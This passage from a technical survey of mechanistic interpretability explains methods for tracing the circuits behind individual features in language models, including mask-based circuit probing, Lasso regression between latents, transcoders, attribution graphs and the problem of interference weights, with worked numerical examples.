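where s is the cosine similarity between two masked outputs. Suppose a batch has two singular and two plural sentences. If all the outputs are unrelated, with similarity 0, the ratio is 1/3. If outputs with the same label point the same way and those with different labels point in opposite directions, it is e/(e + 2/e), or about 0.79. A further term penalises the number of neurons in the mask.

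The mask values start as fractions and move toward 0 or 1 during training. Each one is σ(βs), where s is learned and β rises gradually to 200. With s = 0.02, the mask value is about 0.505 when β is 1, and about 0.98 when β is 200. At the end, the method keeps every neuron with a positive s and removes the rest.

Lepori and colleagues then apply two tests. In the first, they pick one random example for each value of the variable and assign every held-out input the value of the example whose masked output is closest to its own. An ordinary probe, trained on thousands of examples, might learn to compute the variable itself. A classifier with one example per value can learn very little, so high accuracy means that the masked block has already separated the values. In the second test, they remove the chosen neurons from the full model and measure the effect on its performance.

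#### Which algorithm does the model use?

Their first experiment used a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). Because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the model could either subtract two squares or multiply a sum by a difference. Circuit probing on the attention block gave a clear answer:

| Variable | Accuracy of the masked output | Share of parameters in the circuit | Model's accuracy after ablation |
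|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Chance for the squares is about 50%, because usually only two numbers share a square modulo 113 and one of them may be the reference example. The ablations are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing any half of an attention block might ruin the model. Other tests support the same conclusion, however. Replacing the model's internal value of a² with the value for another number produced the matching answer 98% of the time. The model also learned to compute a² faster than an untrained model did, but learned to compute a + b more slowly.

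The second experiment used a model trained on two tasks. Both require the variable a modulo 29. The first also requires b modulo 31, and the second c modulo 23. Removing the circuit for a left an accuracy of about 3.7% on both tasks. Removing the circuit for b left 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, and removing the circuit for c left 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second. The model therefore computes b and c at least partly in separate places, but the separation is incomplete. It appeared when the researchers ablated only one of the block's weight matrices, after finding that the two circuits overlapped almost completely in the other.

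#### Agreement in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues also looked for the variable that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", and the one that makes a reflexive pronoun agree with the noun it refers to, as in "the consultants injured themselves". They trained each mask on 2,000 sentence openings and tested on 1,000 others. For verbs, the model succeeded if it scored the correct choice of "is" or "are" higher than the wrong one.

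In GPT2-small, both circuits had their clearest effect in the attention block of layer 6. Removing either circuit substantially reduced the model's performance on the type of agreement that circuit handles, including in sentences with two distracting nouns instead of the one used in training. Removing the same number of other neurons, chosen at random from the same block, had no such effect. The two circuits shared few neurons, even though both carry grammatical number to a later word.

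In GPT2-medium, the researchers found a reflexive circuit in layer 7 but no circuit whose removal clearly impaired verb agreement. They suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, which a search confined to one block would miss. A negative result from circuit probing therefore doesn't show that the model fails to compute the variable.

That restriction also limits what the method can show about where a feature comes from. A circuit in layer 6 doesn't explain how earlier layers detect that "keys" is plural. To find out, Lepori and colleagues ran a separate search at the noun itself, which led to the first MLP in GPT2-small and the second in GPT2-medium.

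### Regression between latents

Masks become very large when the parts are latents, because a mask over all connections needs one adjustable number for each, and two layers with 32,768 latents each have over a billion possible connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* introduces CircuitLasso, which runs the model once on each text, records the latents, and predicts each latent from those in the layer before, without using masks or interventions.

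For a single target latent with activation yₘ on text m, and earlier latents with activations zᵢₘ, the regression minimises

Σₘ (yₘ − Σᵢ aᵢzᵢₘ)² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

This is the Lasso, a standard linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Every latent with a nonzero aᵢ becomes a parent of the target, and repeating the regression with each parent as the target extends the circuit towards the input. Explaining one feature requires no matched texts, and the first step fits only 32,768 coefficients.

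CircuitLasso was fast on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits. It took an average of 16 seconds per case, compared with 49 for EAP-IG, the integrated-gradient method described earlier. The two methods were about equally accurate on the 16 synthetic cases, but neither was very accurate. CircuitLasso made an average of 2.3 errors per circuit, counting both missing and spurious edges, and EAP-IG made 2.2. The true circuits have only 3.3 edges on average, so always returning an empty graph would produce 3.3 errors. On average, CircuitLasso found 40% of the true edges and EAP-IG found 49%. In four cases, CircuitLasso found none.

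The researchers applied the regression to latents in GPT2-small, using 8,551 sentences from a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English. One latent in the last layer responds to words ending in "-self". The regression traced it back through similar latents in the previous four layers, which is plausible because the residual stream carries information forward. It also connected the latent to one for hunger and thirst. The researchers call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur together in the data, in sentences like "He said that himself was hungry."

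An edge in such a graph means that the earlier latent helps predict the later one across the chosen texts, but changing the earlier latent may not change the later one. Suppose latents A and B both have an activation of 1 on every citation and 0 elsewhere, and the model computes the target as 2A. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly and have the same penalty, so the regression can't identify A as the true parent. Ablating A in one run and B in another would show that only A affects the target.

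The regression can also miss real parents. The latent for "short" that keeps a "starts with S" latent at zero matters on very few texts, so including it may not reduce the squared error enough to offset the penalty. CircuitLasso also averages each latent over all the tokens in a sentence, which removes the position information that a citation circuit depends on.

The validation only partly establishes that the regression's predictors are causes. The researchers ablated latents in GPT-2 itself and got results comparable to those of an intervention-based method. But they ablated edges by setting coefficients to zero in the regression model, which can only confirm that the regression relies on its own coefficients. They describe the method as a way to find the rough structure of a circuit and warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects. For a single feature, it would be sensible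 to use regression to select a few dozen candidate parents and then patch each one in the real model.

### When the search builds the circuit

Regression can indicate a connection the model doesn't have. Learning a mask has a related problem, because it searches so many subnetworks that it may find one that computes the right answer in a way the full model doesn't. Masks can create new abilities. Cao and colleagues describe how earlier researchers taught a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to perform new tasks just by learning which weights to switch off.

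In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects. On new sentences where such a phrase described an indirect object, the model was right 47.0% of the time. They then trained a mask on some of the new sentences, and the resulting subnetwork scored 91.4% on the others. When the phrase described the subject, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 57.0%.

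Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the trained model implements an algorithm for these sentences. But only the mask was trained on the new sentence type, so training it may have created some of that algorithm. Either way, a subnetwork that translates sentences the full model always gets wrong cannot explain what the full model does with them.

The choice of objective can prevent this error. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, searches that maximised the score gap between the right and wrong name in a sentence found circuits with gaps above 15, while the full model's gap was about 4. An objective based on matching the feature's original activation penalises circuits that overshoot it.

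Matching the original values still doesn't guarantee that the circuit computes them in the original way. A direct check is to run the same search on a network that never learned the computation. Cao and colleagues did this by replacing BERT's trained weights with random ones, first everywhere except in the word embeddings and then everywhere:

| Task | Trained BERT | Only embeddings trained | All weights random |
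|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The search scored 87.5 on parts of speech even with random weights in every layer above the embeddings, so some of that score comes from the embeddings and the classifier trained along with the mask. The difference between the columns is the evidence that BERT's layers compute a property, and it is large for dependencies and small for parts of speech. For a single feature, the equivalent check would be to shuffle the weights below it and train a mask to reproduce the activations recorded from the real model. If that worked nearly as well, the original circuit would be weak evidence of how the model computes the feature.

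Another control is to search for a variable that the task does not require. Lepori and colleagues trained a model on a² + b and looked for b². The circuit they found identified b² with 54.9% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while ordinary probes reached 100%. Yet removing this circuit still destroyed the model's performance. A drop in performance after ablation therefore cannot confirm a circuit unless a separate test shows that the circuit computes the intended variable.

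Comparing the circuit with random ones of the same size helps rule out general damage. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all of its random counterparts. For circuits made of latents, random sets drawn from the whole dictionary would consist mostly of inactive latents. Removing those changes nothing, so almost any circuit would look important by comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* considers 425,984 latents in Gemma-2-2B, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them receive a nonzero score on a given example, so it draws its random sets from latents that received a nonzero score on at least one training example.

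## Tracing a feature backwards through transcoders

With transcoders, an analyst can calculate connections instead of searching for them with masks or fitting them with regressions. Once transcoders replace the MLP layers below a target latent, the latent's activation becomes a sum of contributions from earlier latents, attention heads and token embeddings, each with a short formula.

### What a transcoder computes

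Dunefsky and colleagues train a wide, sparse MLP to imitate each of the model's own MLP layers. For an MLP input x, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry zᵢ is the activation of one latent. Row i of W_enc is the latent's encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector dᵢ, the direction that the latent adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

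‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term makes the transcoder match the MLP's output, and the second keeps most latents at zero. GPT2-small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each of its transcoders has 24,576 latents.

Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. They judged each latent by the examples that activated it most strongly, which can mislead. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, swapping in a transcoder also hurt the model's predictions no more than swapping in an SAE with equally sparse activations.

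### Splitting an activation into contributions

Let e be the encoder vector of the target latent and b its bias. The latent's activation is ReLU(e · x + b), where x is the sum of everything that earlier parts have added to the residual stream. If the latent is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so each earlier part contributes the dot product of e with its output. For an earlier MLP layer, the transcoder splits that output into latents:

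e · MLP(x′) ≈ e · TC(x′) = Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · e) + a constant

where x′ is the input to the earlier layer. The contribution of latent i to the target is therefore

zᵢ × (dᵢ · e)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product is input-invariant because it depends only on trained weights. If an earlier latent has an activation of 5 and a dot product of 0.8 with the target, it contributes 4. Another latent with a dot product of 2 has a stronger connection but contributes nothing if its activation is zero, though it might be the target's main input on a different text.

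SAEs placed before and after the original MLP do not allow this separation, because the derivative linking their latents changes with the text. An analyst might find that a latent for Polish surnames drives the target on one text, but not learn whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another.

Contributions from other tokens arrive through attention heads. With the attention weight A(t,s) held fixed, source token s contributes

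A(t,s) × (p · x_s), where p = (W_O W_V)ᵀ e

to the target at token t. The vector p works like an encoder vector for the source token, so the same formula applies there. If the attention weight is 0.5 and a year latent at the source has an activation of 4 and a dot product of 1.5 with p, it contributes 0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3.

Token embeddings are part of the sum too. Multiplying e by the embedding matrix, W_Eᵀ e, gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, a list that Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. It shows, without running the model on any text, how much each token would directly contribute to the latent. For one latent in GPT2-small's first MLP layer, the top tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Eastern European surnames.

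A de-embedding covers only the direct route from a token to a latent, so it is most informative in the first layer, where latents mostly respond to single tokens. For a later latent, an analyst can find the first-layer latents with the strongest connections to it and look at their de-embeddings. This also works through an attention head, with p in place of e. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the most relevant latents in layer 10 had their strongest connections, through one head, to first-layer latents with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. GPT2-small has only 100 such tokens in a vocabulary of over 50,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (Some other strong connections between weights are just noise.)

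### The greedy search

To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues apply these formulas repeatedly:

1. Run the model on a text, store its activations, and choose the target latent at one token.
2. Calculate the contribution of every earlier latent at that token, every pair of an earlier head and a source token, and the token's embedding. Keep the N highest.
3. For each part kept, replace e with a vector that passes the credit further back. For latent i this is (e · dᵢ) eᵢ, and for a head it is A(t,s) p.
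4. Repeat from there for a fixed number of rounds, keeping only the N best paths after each round.
5. Merge the paths into one graph. Add up the contributions of a part that appears in several paths, but count any shared stretch only once.

Suppose the latent that contributed 4 to the target has an activation of 5, and 3 of that comes from a first-layer latent. The later latent's connection to the target is 0.8, so the first-layer latent contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the target's activation.

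Layer normalisation complicates this slightly, and the search treats it as multiplication by a constant measured on the text. A greater limitation is that the algorithm keeps the most positive contributions rather than those largest in magnitude, so it drops even strong inhibitory inputs.

### Guessing a latent's meaning from its circuit

A researcher who already knows what activates a latent may notice only the parts of a circuit that fit that knowledge. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine latents at random from the layer 8 transcoder of GPT2-small (the ninth of its 12 layers) and tried to work out what each detects without seeing any text that activates it. They could use activations, circuits and de-embeddings, but could refer to texts and tokens only by number.

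For latent 355, they began with token 37 of text 5701, where the activation was 11.9. The strongest contributions at that token came from two first-layer latents whose top tokens were variants of the semicolon. Other contributions came through attention heads from latents at earlier tokens. The latent one token earlier had years such as 1973 and 1967 at the top of its de-embedding. A layer 6 latent two tokens earlier connected most strongly to first-layer latents for Eastern European and English surnames, and the latent six tokens earlier was for an opening bracket.

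A second text gave a similar pattern, along with a latent for words like "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that latent 355 detects semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by looking at the latent's strongest examples. Text 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Many of the strongest examples also have a comma before the year, but the circuit contained no comma latent. Removing the comma from a test citation only reduced the activation from 12.5 to 12.1, so in this case the circuit showed what the latent responds to more accurately than the examples did. The year information came through a head in layer 5 on the first text and a head in layer 2 on the second, so even this apparently pure latent can receive the same information by more than one route.

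The other eight cases were less consistent:

| Guess from the circuit | What activates the latent | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The word "All" | The same | Success |
| Someone saying something in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
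| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things, in any text | Mostly a success |
| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Various local contexts | Failure |

In seven of the nine cases, the researchers also did not let themselves check which first-layer latents were active, since these nearly reveal the words of the text. Correct guesses without that information are good evidence that the circuits contain information about what a latent detects. But the researchers judged their own guesses, and they were generous in counting a "largely uninterpretable" latent as a success.

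The last failure shows a weakness of working from a few texts. The researchers traced three texts that strongly activated the latent, and their guess fitted many of its strongest examples, but many of the weaker ones were quite different. A circuit traced only from strong activations can miss part of what a latent does, as can a list of top examples.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to larger models at the AI company Anthropic. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer but help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

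ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a_k holds the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ. Cross-layer transcoders make graphs simpler when successive layers all strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them with latents in the first layer.

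Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest one in place of every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. (They chose prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.)

To explain the model's behaviour on a particular prompt, they make the match exact by fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adding error terms, as Marks and colleagues do for SAEs.

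With everything else fixed, the only remaining nonlinearity is each latent's own threshold, so one latent affects another's pre-activation linearly. The edge between them is the first latent's activation multiplied by a weight. This weight sums the contributions of every path from the first latent's decoder vectors to the second's encoder vector, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. All the edges into a latent sum to its pre-activation.

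A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if a latent supplies 60% of the target's input and an embedding supplies 50% of that latent's input, the embedding has an influence of 0.3 on the target by this route. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Unlike the greedy search, the algorithm can keep inhibitory connections because it uses absolute values.

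### Starting from a feature instead of an output word

Ameisen and colleagues start their graphs from the model's next-token prediction. To explain a feature, an analyst can instead start from the target latent's pre-activation. The edge formula stays the same, but pruning is then based on influence on the target latent.

As with gradients, this choice works for an inactive target, and the graph then shows which inputs keep it below its threshold. By default, attribution graphs leave out inactive latents, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide the reason for a model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents. Ameisen and colleagues look for such cases by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

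Pruning may have removed the inputs that matter to the target from an existing graph for the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for concepts such as toxicity and built graphs that explain the probe's score, e · x, where e is the probe direction. For the same prompts, they also built graphs that explain the next token. To measure how different the two kinds of graph are, they ablated the latents that appeared in only one of them.

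In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latents found only in the toxicity graph reduced the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the output graph changed the next token every time but left the score at 101.8. An output graph would have missed latents responsible for more than half of the toxicity score.

The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Ablating the latents specific to the probe lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8, but also changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same ablation had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. Ablating the latents that both graphs shared also reduced Gemma's toxicity score by 66.

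### Open tools and replications

Most researchers can't trace Claude's internals, but they can use these methods on open models. According to Neuronpedia, participants in the Anthropic Fellows program released a library called Circuit Tracer, which supports both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders for several small models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a second library called Attribute. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides tools for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs. Palit and colleagues have published code that starts from a direction inside the model, which is the closest to what is needed to trace a feature circuit. *ADAG* (2026) summarizes a feature's inputs by using gradients to estimate what share of its activation comes from each token of the prompt.

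Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,800 hours. Using ready-made transcoders avoids this training, but the target must then be one of their latents or a direction that the analyst defines separately.

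Neuronpedia reports that independent versions of the method have reproduced many of the original findings. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied the method to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the circuit in the largest model contains latents for "accountant" that lead the model to output "an" rather than "a". Ablating latents like these made "an" less likely, but had almost no effect on prompts where the right answer was "a".

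One earlier finding did not replicate well. Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen a rhyming word in advance and written a line of verse to end on it. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but seldom planned the rest of the line around it. The models may really differ in this respect, so the result doesn't necessarily count against the method. All these studies explain outputs, and there has been much less replication for circuits that explain a single latent.

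### Choosing latents before describing them

A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of latents, and having a language model describe each one takes time and money. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, therefore select the important latents first and describe only those. Their basic score adapts attribution patching to cross-layer transcoders:

score = Σₛ (Δa · Wₛ) · ∇ₛL

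Here Δa is the difference in the latent's activation between the clean and matched texts, Wₛ is the vector the latent writes at site s, and ∇ₛL is the gradient of the measured quantity at that site.

A second version looks for latents that matter only in combination. For a latent b near the cut-off and a latent c already in the circuit, it calculates

synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the measured quantity those latents restore. In the earlier example of ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5), restoring either input alone gives 0 and restoring both gives 0.5, so the synergy is 0.5. To limit the cost, the method tests each candidate with only eight partners and uses the median.

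Chen and colleagues tested this method in Llama-3.2-1B on the task of choosing between two names. Limited to 50 latents per prompt (counting a latent at two tokens twice), the circuits kept 30% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 27% for the basic score and 15% for an adapted version of relevance patching. With 200 latents, this method and the basic score both kept 43%. When measured by the output distribution instead, 50 latents chosen with synergy did about as well as 75 chosen by the other methods, which would leave a third fewer latents to describe.

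The gain from synergy is small compared with the variation between prompts, and even the larger circuits lost more than half of the preference. PIE selects latents for a task's output, so to explain a single feature, L and M would have to measure the target feature's activation or pre-activation.

### Explaining where heads attend

All the graphs so far hold attention patterns fixed. They can show that a year's information reached the semicolon through a certain head, but not why the head attended to the year. Sometimes this is the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph for the next word has direct edges from "Sally" latents to the output "Sally", but it omits that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless"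 in many such cases.

In principle, latents can explain attention as well. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of two residual streams, so writing each stream as a sum of latents turns the score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ Ω dⱼ)

where i runs over latents at the destination, j runs over latents at the source, and Ω is the query-key matrix that ACC++ also uses. A semicolon latent with an activation of 2 and a year latent with an activation of 3 add 3 to the score if the weight between them is 0.5. With 100 latents on each side, every head has 10,000 such pairs to consider for each pair of tokens.

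*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) is another attempt to break attention scores into interpretable parts, as ACC++ does with directions from the head's weights. HeadVis, an open tool described in Anthropic's online interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, shows how SAE latents affect where a head attends and what it copies.

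Training a model for sparser attention can make its circuits simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines how a model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". In the sparse model, five key-query pairs carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the output. The same analysis of the ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit.

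These methods are not yet standard. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, still holds attention fixed and calls explaining it "a separate, harder problem". Holding attention fixed hardly matters for a feature that depends on one token, such as the latent for "All", but for a feature that depends on context, it leaves the attention pattern of every head in the circuit unexplained.

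### Shortcuts that the model does not take

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that cross-layer transcoders may oversimplify because their training can favour replacing a computation of several steps with a single step.

The clearest demonstration is a toy network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents activated on whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from them would show the inputs causing the answer but omit the intermediate XORs, which the network needs to produce it.

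The sparsity penalty explains why. For each latent it is

λ tanh(c ‖W‖ a)

where a is the activation, c is a constant, and W joins all of the latent's decoder vectors into one long vector. Suppose a computation needs a vector of length 1 in each of two layers. If one latent writes both, ‖W‖ is √2, or about 1.4. Using two latents with the same activation means paying for a length of 1 twice. When the penalty is roughly proportional to length, the single latent costs about 30% less. When activations are large, the tanh levels off and the saving approaches half.

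The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders led to different explanations of how the model continues the text of a common software licence. The ordinary ones indicated that general latents for verbs contribute to the continuation, while the cross-layer ones made it look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so either explanation could be wrong.

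Ameisen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph hid. But merging repeated steps also helps, because a trace through many similar latents breaks off if one is missing. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations and compared the effects in the model and its replacement, cross-layer transcoders did about as well as ordinary ones.

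Ordinary transcoders can also learn false mechanisms. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. When about 5% of the training examples were one repeated input, with a 1 in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder developed a latent just for that input. It could then produce the right output with one active latent instead of three, but the original layer had no mechanism specific to that input.

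Penalising differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and the layer removed the false latent but slightly distorted some others. Olah describes these results as very preliminary. A practical way to check a feature circuit is to trace the target with both kinds of transcoder and be suspicious of any step that appears in only one of the graphs, particularly if it jumps over many layers.

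### When the replacement and the model disagree

When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs in GPT2-small with transcoders, the citation latent's activation on a test citation fell from 12.5 to 4.9. The circuit correctly showed which kinds of input activate the latent, but it did not account for most of the activation.

Transcoders caused a different problem for the "caught" latent, removing most of the distinction between two uses of the word. That distinction is a large part of what the latent detects. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place, the values were 16.5 and 9.0.

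Errors tend to build up when transcoders replace many layers at once. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that, in image models, both kinds of transcoder stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only the last few layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer at every position. The greedy search and attribution graphs reduce this problem by taking their activations from the original model. Whatever the transcoders miss then appears as error terms or goes unrecorded.

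An error term has no inputs, so the trace ends there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not determine what had activated the refusal latents.

A replacement that matches the original activations may still respond differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing a latent's activation in both versions of the 18-layer model. One layer later, the effects in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. They also ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The measured effects of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. The graphs are therefore useful for finding candidates, but longer paths need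 more checking.

If an analyst holds attention fixed and changes a latent, its direct effect on the target will almost certainly match the graph, because both come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the indirect effects provide a real test. For example, if the graph shows a year latent activating a citation latent, which then activates the target, the analyst can suppress the year latent and check whether the target falls as far as the graph predicts.

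## Reading a feature's inputs from the weights

A circuit traced on one text omits any input that was inactive on that text. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues mistook one latent for a biology detector, but it also responds to chemistry. If a chemistry latent feeds it, a circuit traced on a text about biology would not include that input.

The input-invariant dot product that connects an earlier latent to the target doesn't have this limitation. An analyst can therefore list the target's connections to all earlier latents without running the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, where a latent s writes to several layers before the target t reads the stream, the connection is

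V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

where d_s,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ and e_t is the target's encoder vector. If the largest connections were always real inputs, this list would show everything that could directly activate the target. Often they aren't.

### Interference

Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest connections of a latent that makes their 18-layer model name a game. Many linked it to latents with no clear relation to games. Superposition is the likely cause, because any overlap between two latents' directions produces a connection, whether or not the model uses it.

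Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, and the target is a citation-semicolon latent with encoder vector (2, 1) and a bias of −2.5. Three earlier latents write to the stream:

| Earlier latent | Decoder vector | Connection to target | Target's pre-activation if only this latent is active, at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year just before | (1, 0) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Opening bracket earlier | (0, 1) | 1 | −1.5 |
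| Recipe | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | −0.3 |

In a citation, the year and bracket latents are both active, so the pre-activation is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the target activates. The recipe latent has the largest connection of the three, but on an ordinary recipe the target's pre-activation stays below zero. The recipe latent and the target are never active together, so the connection has no effect on the target's activation. If a recipe also activated the year or bracket latent at the same token, the pre-activation would reach 1.7 or 0.7 and the target would wrongly activate.

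Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so 9,900 of the 10,000 connections have no purpose. They trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, while the interfering ones were unrelated across the two runs. In a different toy network, which had to learn a more complex computation, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them.

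*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

They rewrote the model as 331 million connections among tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs, and estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect increased the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing the smallest connections instead increased it far more. But large connections aren't always misleading. One latent for Chinese text had its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

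### Reweighting connections with data

Interfering connections often link latents that are never active together, so activations recorded on real text can help filter them out. Ameisen and colleagues do this with target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier latent and the target, and E is an average over a dataset. The fraction is the earlier latent's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. The researchers chose this weighting because weak activations are often polysemantic.

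In the example above, the year and bracket latents have an activation of 1 whenever the target is active, so their connections stay at 2 and 1. The recipe latent's connection falls from 2.2 to 0. For the game-name latent, sorting by TWERA put many more interpretable connections at the top and kept the sensible ones from the original list, including a latent for Ultimate frisbee.

An experiment on image models suggests that combining weights with activation data identifies important latents better than using either alone. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, multiplied each connection by how often its two latents were active together. They then ablated the ten latents with the strongest resulting connections in the circuit for each of 50 image classes. In CLIP, this reduced classification accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, compared with 0.48 when the ten were chosen by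 raw connections and 0.50 when they were chosen by joint activity alone. Two other models showed the same ordering, with smaller differences. These results concern the models' classifications, so they are only indirect evidence about what activates a particular latent.

A drawback of TWERA is that its values depend on the dataset. Suppose a latent for "et al." connects to the target with a weight of 2 and has an activation of 1 whenever it is active. If it is active in 80% of the cases where the target is active in medical papers, but only 10% in history books, its TWERA is 1.6 on the papers and 0.2 on the books, even though the model's weights are the same.

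TWERA values can also differ greatly from the raw connections. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small connections had high TWERA values, so the method does more than remove interference. They also note that it handles inhibition poorly. For example, suppose a latent for "short" keeps a "starts with S" latent at zero. The two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero, even though that connection is why the second latent is inactive.

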